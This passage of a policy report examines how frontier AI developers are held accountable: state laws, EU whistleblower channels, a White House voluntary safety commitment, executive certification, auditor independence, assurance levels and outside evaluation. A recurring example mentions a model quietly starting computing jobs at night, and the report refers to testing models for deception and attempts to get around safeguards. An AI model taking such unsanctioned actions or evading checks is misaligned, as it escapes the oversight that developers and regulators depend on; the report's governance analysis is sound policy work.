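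| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting tool and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive | Protection for staff who handle severe risks | No provision in the Act |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the power to check. The report argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the attorney general may have trouble detecting false statements, despite having the power to punish them.

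### Protection for staff who report

Employees can fill some of that gap, because they know which tests the company ran. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what has happened to their report.

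A tester who discovers that the company skipped a rerun is clearly covered, but the clerk who noticed a model starting jobs at night probably isn't, because tracking computing costs is not risk management. California's general whistleblower law would protect the clerk for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but an odd bill is weak grounds for suspecting one. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, so staff there have to rely on the state's general employment law. Illinois will let covered employees use the attorney general's existing hotline for workplace complaints, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

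The EU's reporting tool is open to more people, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, who can all report anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Protection from retaliation comes from a separate law, the Whistleblowing Directive, which each member state has to write into national law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is uncertain how far staff can enforce these protections in some countries, and the Commission found shortcomings in 2024, including in the measures against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels but would probably have to rely on Californian law for protection.

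Speaking up inside a company may not be enough. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that account is right, the company had the information, but no one was obliged to act on it. A protected report to the state might have changed that, if someone had sent it and an official had understood it.

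### The White House commitment

The newest American instrument has no legal penalty. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Five companies sent their chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and, for xAI, Elon Musk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the sixth. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four steps that each company is to take:

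1. Put in place internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
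3. Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the teams that run the controls, receive their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The document says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but they are voluntary for now, and Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the FTC, the agency best placed to treat a broken promise as deception. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data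 centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised them before.

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is softer. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The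 Jerusalem Post.

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with a firm that has never tested a model. The published commitments don't define independence or specify the audit standard, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. Stan points out that they also set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditor's job is unclear too. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work, but the December statement has both the auditor and the internal team monitoring "model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. The companies set the minimum standards themselves. The accord calls for a team, an auditor and a committee, but not a risk owner.

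California law could unintentionally give the commitment some force. If a developer copies the four steps into the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then doesn't carry them out, the state can penalise it. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the steps out of the framework.

### The case for personal accountability

All of these penalties fall on companies. None of the instruments requires an executive to certify that a model is safe, or penalizes an executive whose certification turns out to be false. Financial regulation does both, and people who want the same for AI usually have two precedents in mind.

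Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016. After the financial crisis, regulators had found it hard to hold individual bankers to account because responsibility was spread across committees. Now a senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if it proves that the manager didn't take reasonable steps. It is also a crime for a senior manager to make a reckless decision that causes the bank to fail.

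The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification for every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material untruth, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and one who does so wilfully for up to twenty.

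Applied to AI, the British model would make the head of product answer for whether the company handled a risk reasonably, while the American model would have the chief executive sign the risk report.

The argument for doing either is that shareholders pay a corporate fine, and by the time it is imposed, the executive who approved the release may have collected the bonus and left. This is persuasive for hired managers. It is weaker for founders with large stakes, who lose money when the company does, although a founder worth billions may hardly notice the loss.

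Accountability also binds only if executives behave differently when they have something of their own to lose. There is some evidence that the consequences reach them. Xue Wang (2010), in *Increased Disclosure Requirements and Corporate Governance Decisions*, found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, finance chiefs at companies with weak controls earned less and lost their jobs more often. In a British regulator's 2020 evaluation, most banks said the new regime had improved behaviour, but banks have reasons to tell their regulator that its rules work.

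The argument also depends on someone having had power over the risk before things went wrong. The British regime requires large firms to assign every area of the business to a senior manager in advance. A similar rule would have made a manager responsible, at least on paper, for the model that started jobs at night, but it wouldn't have moved the clerk's message out of the billing queue.

The weakest step is the assumption that a regulator can tell reasonable precautions from unreasonable ones. Accountants have detailed standards for sound bookkeeping, but nobody has an equivalent for testing whether a model could help build a weapon. If a chief executive certifies that a model is safe, even the best experts may be unable to establish whether that is true. But the executive could truthfully certify that the company ran every test in its framework, recorded every result including the bad ones,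 and passed the safety officer's objections to the board. An investigator could check each of those statements against the files, so for now certification seems much better suited to them.

Enforcement also has to be quick enough to matter. The British bank TSB botched a move to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022 and fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the failure. An AI developer that releases a major model roughly every 110 days would release about sixteen more in five years.

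### Objections

Some critics think the fines are too small to make accountability binding, and the state laws support their view. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, takes in about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for that developer and trivial for the largest companies, though the state can fine each violation separately, which helps a little. The EU's fines are percentage-based, so they grow with the company, and its power to take a model off the market could cost a company far more than the fine. Private lawsuits may add to these costs. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer fraud law. If anything, small corporate fines are a reason to want personal penalties, since a fine of £81,620 matters much more to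 an individual than to a bank.

Personal liability might also deter good candidates. People who could run safety at a frontier developer can find well-paid work elsewhere without risking a ban or prosecution. Finance offers only weak evidence of this. In Wang's study, finance chiefs at companies with strong controls earned more after Sarbanes-Oxley, which suggests that employers could pay for the added risk. British firms have complained about slow approvals, and in 2025 the government proposed cutting the regulators' deadline from three months to two, but banks still filled the jobs. A candidate who refuses to take the blame without a say over launches may even help the company by raising the problem before an accident happens.

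Scapegoating is a more serious worry. Federal prosecutors first charged a chief executive with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley over the fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted the executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him liable and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. In an AI company, the natural scapegoat is a safety officer who signs the assessment but can't stop the launch. The British requirement to write down responsibilities in advance gives some protection, because a regulator can compare the officer's responsibilities with the officer's powers. Requiring the chief executive's signature would be safer still, since the chief executive can't claim to have lacked authority.

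Executives who fear punishment may also hide what they know, or avoid finding out. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers relied less on accounting estimates, which auditors check, to make profits look better. They relied more on real decisions that are harder to challenge, such as cutting research spending to hit a target. An AI company under similar pressure would be more likely to stop testing at 57 percent, or choose an easier test, than to forge a score.

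The usual reply is to punish managers more heavily for hiding bad results than for reporting them, so that a manager who reports a score of 63 is safer than one who hides it. Protection for whistleblowers supports this. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint. Such penalties make it riskier to suppress an existing result. They do much less to stop managers from skipping a test, because there is no result to leak and the manager can say, perhaps truthfully, that the test didn't seem necessary. A company is less able to avoid bad results this way if somebody else chooses the tests.

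## What makes an outside expert independent

### Kinds of outsider

Companies and lawmakers use the phrase "outside expert" for people who do quite different jobs. Suppose again that a developer's new model scores 57 percent on its biology test, where the limit is 60. An outsider's job determines what they can say about that score.

- A subject specialist, such as a virologist, can say whether the questions cover the steps that really stop people from making a weapon. Most virologists wouldn't know whether a better prompt would have raised the score.
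- A model evaluator can say whether 57 is the best the model can do. METR and Apollo Research are two groups that do this work.
- An auditor of practices can say whether the company ran the test its framework promised, on the model it then sold, and whether the person who approved the release saw the score. All of this can be in order even if the test was useless.
- An adviser can say what the company should do about the score. The company chooses the question and may ignore the answer.
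- A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can say whether the score looks worrying to people with classified knowledge of weapons.

A company that showed its test to one virologist can truthfully say the model had outside expert review, even if nobody outside the company checked the score.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes combining these skills under a lead auditor, who would bring in specialists as needed and take responsibility for the whole conclusion. The audit would cover the company rather than a single model, because an auditor who examines only a well-guarded public product learns little about a riskier model that only the staff use, or about a server from which a thief could copy a model. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out such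 audits, including METR and Apollo, and so have an interest in creating demand for them.

### Six parts of independence

Independence has six parts: ownership, payment, choice of method, access, control over publication, and later employment.

Share ownership is the simplest threat to independence, because an evaluator who holds shares in a developer loses money if a bad finding hurts the company. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Indirect holdings are harder to rule out, since anyone with an ordinary index fund may own a little of Google.

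Payment can influence an evaluator even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the evaluator may want the next contract. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of their fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, every client of an AI audit firm could easily exceed that share.

An evaluator also needs to choose the method. If the developer supplies the biology test, the evaluator can confirm the reported score but can't find out whether a harder test would have given a different result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and pass marks, and to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

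The terms of access determine what an evaluator can find. They also have to keep the evaluator's tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried out a setup with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute that prevents the evaluator from taking the model and the developer from seeing the test. So far they have used it only on small systems that no customer relies on.

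An expert's independence also depends on who decides what the public reads. Developers usually give evaluators access under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and can strongly influence what gets published. Some don't disclose who the evaluator was. A reader who finds three favourable outside reports on a model can't tell whether a fourth went unpublished. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and protect its secrets, but not rewrite the conclusions.

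The last part of independence concerns later employment. Evaluators who hope to work for the developer have a reason to please it, even if they own no shares and charge no fee.

Hardly any evaluator has all six. University researchers who test a chatbot through an ordinary subscription take no money from the developer, choose their own questions and publish what they like. But they see only the finished product with its filters on, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that an attacker could get around. A firm that tests the unreleased model under contract can switch the filters off, but the developer may have chosen the test dates, and the report may need the developer's approval. An accounting firm may own no shares in the developer and write its own report, but still hope to sell the developer a large consulting project.

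Government institutes don't need the developer's money, but they can depend on its goodwill for access if no law requires the developer to grant it. They also depend on politicians. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Fall gave no reason, but CAISI was thought to have lost influence in a struggle within the Trump administration over who should lead on AI. An institute in that position can be independent of every AI company and still find it hard to publish something its government dislikes.

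### When the experts used to work there

The administration first chose Colin Burns to lead CAISI but replaced him with Fall because, Kahn reports, Burns had once worked for Anthropic. The concern was reasonable, since CAISI tests the models of Anthropic and its competitors. But experience at a frontier developer is one of the best qualifications for the job. Someone who has trained such models knows which tricks raise a test score, where a bad result might be hidden, and what to ask when an engineer says a file no longer exists.

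Most industries protect auditors' independence with a cooling-off period, which keeps people from auditing a company they have recently left or joining one they have just audited. In AI, a long cooling-off period could leave experts out of date, because someone who waits a year is about three major models behind. Many experts also hold shares in a former employer, which they can't easily sell if the company is private. Brundage himself worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

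Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise. Former employees who left recently could join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it, and the auditor would disclose and justify the exception. A former employee could then help bring out a model's full ability on the biology test without deciding what the report says about the company. They admit that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. They would require lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

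The compromise seems workable for testing, where a second team can rerun the work. It is weaker for judgments about people, because nobody can rerun an interview to check for bias. For example, a former employee who interviews old colleagues about the safety culture may be too kind, or too harsh if they left in anger.

California's legislators faced the same choice and ended up with a looser rule. An earlier version of Assembly Bill 1405, a bill on AI auditors, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company during the audit, and to take on an audit if a financial, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors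 can apparently start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

### Four levels of assurance

Even a fully independent auditor's conclusion can be only as strong as the evidence behind it. "An independent auditor found no problem" could describe the result of three weeks of testing or three years of unrestricted inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much the auditor saw and how much they took on trust.

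| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually over a few weeks | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, sample logs, decision records, past incidents and staff, over months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
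| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections, continuously | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

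In our example, an AAL-1 auditor could run a separate biology test and notice if the model did alarmingly well on it. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests, read its records, and check that the model they tested was the one on sale. They might discover that the company had tested the model four times and reported the lowest score. An AAL-3 auditor should discover a second, undisclosed model that scored 70. An AAL-4 auditor should find that model even if the company had falsified its logs to hide it.

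The requirements for independence rise with the level. At AAL-1, a standard disclosure of conflicts of interest is enough. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and more than one source of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. The auditor would also have standing access to the company, much like the outside evaluators that an open letter has proposed embedding at developers. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

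They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best available. They don't recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone yet. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, and their dates for both levels assume heavy investment.

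The main obstacles are probably finding enough qualified people, protecting the developer's secrets, and building tools that can show how a company has used its computing power. Money is less of a problem, because even several million dollars a year would be about 1 percent of revenue for the smallest developers that California's main duties cover, and far less for the largest. The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is also modest. An auditor at that level could honestly report no evidence of danger at a company that was hiding something, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call such a review an audit.

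### Paying the auditor

In most industries that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, to test what happens when the company does neither. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

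Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year to measure emissions and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Under strict written rules, audit teams had to meet technical standards, renew their certification every two years, audit no more than 15 plants a year, and leave each plant after three years. Auditors who cheated could lose their certificate. Yet some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the readings would have cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

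The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced "back-checks". They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, for a random 20 percent of readings.
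4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract little attention. Such false reports were 80 percent less common under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

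Because the researchers made the changes together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years rather than from random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Duflo and colleagues cite supporting evidence from finance that involves much larger firms. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

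### How far Gujarat applies to AI

The Gujarat trial gives a good reason not to rely on certificates and codes of conduct alone. Gujarat had both, but its auditors still skewed their reports in favor of clients who could replace them. An AI developer could likewise influence an auditor without a contract that pays more for good results, if it can drop an auditor who reports bad ones.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few teams that can test their models, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms able to take the same readings. A random draw might send hacking experts to judge a biology test. A public body could instead draw at random from three or four groups that each have the full range of skills, or choose the auditor itself.

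Back-checks could work better for AI in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, unlike a factory's emissions, which change from week to week. A second team could repeat the auditor's test on exactly the same model, which would expose an auditor who invented a score or never ran the test. Repeating the test wouldn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because no instrument measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and two honest teams could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the back-check might therefore discourage an auditor from trying an unusual method that finds something the checkers would miss.

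The plants in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to read the reports and act on them. An audit of an AI company that goes only to the company's own board does not carry that threat of regulatory action.

Evaluators who are paid centrally, or not paid at all, still depend on a developer for access to its next model, and the developer can withhold that access after a critical report. The Gujarat plants had to accept the auditors assigned to them. For the independence of AI evaluators, a similar obligation on developers may matter more than who pays the fee.

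Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which companies pay their own auditors, before the industry grows around it. American policy has so far kept to that arrangement. Under the White House commitment, each company hires its own auditor, and California's new law on verification organisations expressly lets them accept payment from the company they assess.

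### Who approves the auditors

If developers choose and pay their auditors, a separate body could at least decide who is fit to be one. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that supervises the auditors of listed American companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An AI version would write auditing standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The government would approve its standards, but the body would not be a government department, so it might keep up with the industry more easily.

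California has taken a more cautious approach in two laws of 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must do to qualify as an "independent verification organization". According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the applicant's technical expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. Developers don't have to hire such an organisation. If they do, they may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing organisations that, for instance, misrepresent their findings.

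AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence rules if they meet certain conditions, since they already answer to the state's accountancy board.

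Early drafts of SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A later draft replaced this with a state commission that would have set minimum and advanced standards for audits, but legislators dropped that plan too. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that met the identified standards as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

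Virginia's HB 797 tasks a legislative commission with recommending how the state should license AI auditors. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on California's bills, expects a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*). Illinois has its own independence rule for the auditors that its large developers must hire from 2028.

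### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body that would test AI models itself. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would provide most of the funding, partly because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

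The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if that seemed necessary.

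Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Within a week, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from the industry. Officials drafted an executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled. The White House commitment of September does not create such a body.

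Hassabis's plan would address part of the payment problem, because a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient tester. But developers would still collectively fund the tester, and in the early years they could decline to submit a model. Under the PCAOB model, many competing auditors would do the testing and a supervisor would oversee them. A single testing body would need its own supervisor, and that supervision is what FINRA's critics worry about most.

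### Capture and box-ticking

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is meant to police. Critics say this has happened to FINRA. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, complained that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it has an incentive to conclude that brokers are badly supervised, but its count relied on public records.

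AI developers would have at least as much influence over their own body, since a few companies would provide both the money and most of the expertise. Hassabis would put independent experts on the board but doesn't say they should be a majority. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons, but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. These measures would help against one kind of capture, in which companies ignore the rules, but not if the companies had already persuaded the body to write easy ones.

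The usual objection to a government agency is that it would have problems of its own. It might struggle to match the industry's salaries, and the turnover at CAISI suggests that politics can weaken an institute as much as money can. This is a fair reason to keep some distance from government, but not to let the industry control the budget. Congress could set a compulsory levy on developers and let a public authority appoint the board, so that the industry would still pay but have less say over who received the money.

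Audits can also fail through box-ticking, even when everyone is honest. The auditor follows a checklist that leaves out whatever matters most, and the company passes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The center warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Under the early draft of SB 813, for example, a developer might have bought a certificate from a lenient certifier and used it in court against the people its model had harmed.

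Detailed standards make box-ticking easier, but without any standards nobody can tell a good auditor from a bad one. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, a California Chamber of Commerce witness called a register of auditors premature because there were no objective standards for judging them, according to Citizen Portal's summary. The Transparency Coalition replied that the bill was a good first step. Both could be right, because a register lets customers identify auditors and gives them somewhere to complain, but it doesn't show that an auditor can test a model.

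Brundage and colleagues propose standardising the steps of an audit and the format of the report while leaving the auditor free to choose the tests. Auditors would record their methods in enough detail for a supervisor to repeat the work. This seems better than a fixed list of tests, which developers would soon learn to pass, but it requires a supervisor who can tell an original test from a careless one. No such supervisor exists yet. Illinois will require audits from 2028, a year before California's register has to open, so the first legally required audits will probably begin before anyone has had much practice at judging the auditors.

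## When outside experts should be brought in

Even a fully independent expert can do little on a day's notice. Suppose the developer in our example shows its biology test to a virologist the evening before launch. The virologist sees at once that the questions leave out the hardest step in making a weapon, but nobody has time to write new ones, so the score of 57 stands. Laws, codes and company policies use four rules to decide when outsiders come in:

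- at the developer's discretion, whenever the company thinks they would help
- by default, for every model, unless an exemption applies
- on a fixed schedule, such as once a year
- on a trigger, an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that requires outside review

### What outsiders can add at each stage

The best time to call an outsider depends on the job.

| Stage | What an outsider can add | Example |
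|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Dangers the company hasn't listed | A plant scientist asks why every question is about human disease and none about crops |
| Designing the tests | A check that the test measures the ability that matters | A virologist notices that the questions skip the hardest step |
| Running the tests | A check on the scoring, and methods the staff didn't try | An evaluator gets 62 with better prompts |
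| Testing the safeguards | Attacks the staff didn't think of | A chemist gets past a filter by writing a compound's name in an unusual notation |
| Judging the results | Gaps in the argument from the scores to the decision | A reviewer objects that finding no danger in a short test doesn't show there is none |

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside reviews of test design most valuable early, while the company can still change the design. It prefers that outsiders run their own tests shortly before release or afterward, because results from an unfinished model may reflect quirks that later training removes. A developer following this advice would bring in outside experts at least twice.

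Outside experts might add the most before testing starts, by searching for risks the company hasn't listed. No test will find a danger that nobody thought to test for, yet Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks don't provide for such a search.

### At the developer's discretion

The large developers' policies mostly leave the timing to the company. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic commits to "aim to subject Risk Reports to review" by independent outsiders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted similarly soft wording in the February version, which said Anthropic would "work towards a practice of" seeking such review. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to engage experts "across and beyond OpenAI", which a single consultation with one outside expert would arguably satisfy. According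 to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's newer framework provides for outside specialists and independent evaluators who test safeguards and advise its internal safety groups.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, makes the fullest case for discretion. It argues that developers should engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A model far below every danger threshold may need only a quick check of the company's work, while one close to a threshold may need outsiders with their own methods. Requiring the same review for both would waste the time of experts, who are scarce.

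This is a good argument for letting somebody exercise judgment, but not necessarily the developer. Under a discretionary rule, the company that scored 57 against a limit of 60 decides whether a 57 deserves a second opinion. The company can also hardly break a promise to call experts "as appropriate", since it decides what is appropriate. The California and New York laws don't change this much. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the description is the company's own policy commitment and that no audit is required to support it.

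A developer can also change the terms of a voluntary offer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups in November, but Mowshowitz judged that the pilot fell short of the pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also credited OpenAI for acting without being forced to.

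The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, an international declaration on AI safety from a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, leaves room for discretion over when to bring in outside experts. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could claim to comply without changing anything.

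In another, much stronger passage of the declaration, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. But the standards are those that the authorities set or recognise, so the passage has little force in a country without such standards. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text for lacking force.

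### By default, with exemptions

Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a company that has signed the Code must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security. The company must give them adequate access, information, computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs, or the model's responses to them, without the evaluators' permission.

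The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to show three things for the risk in question:

1. It can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

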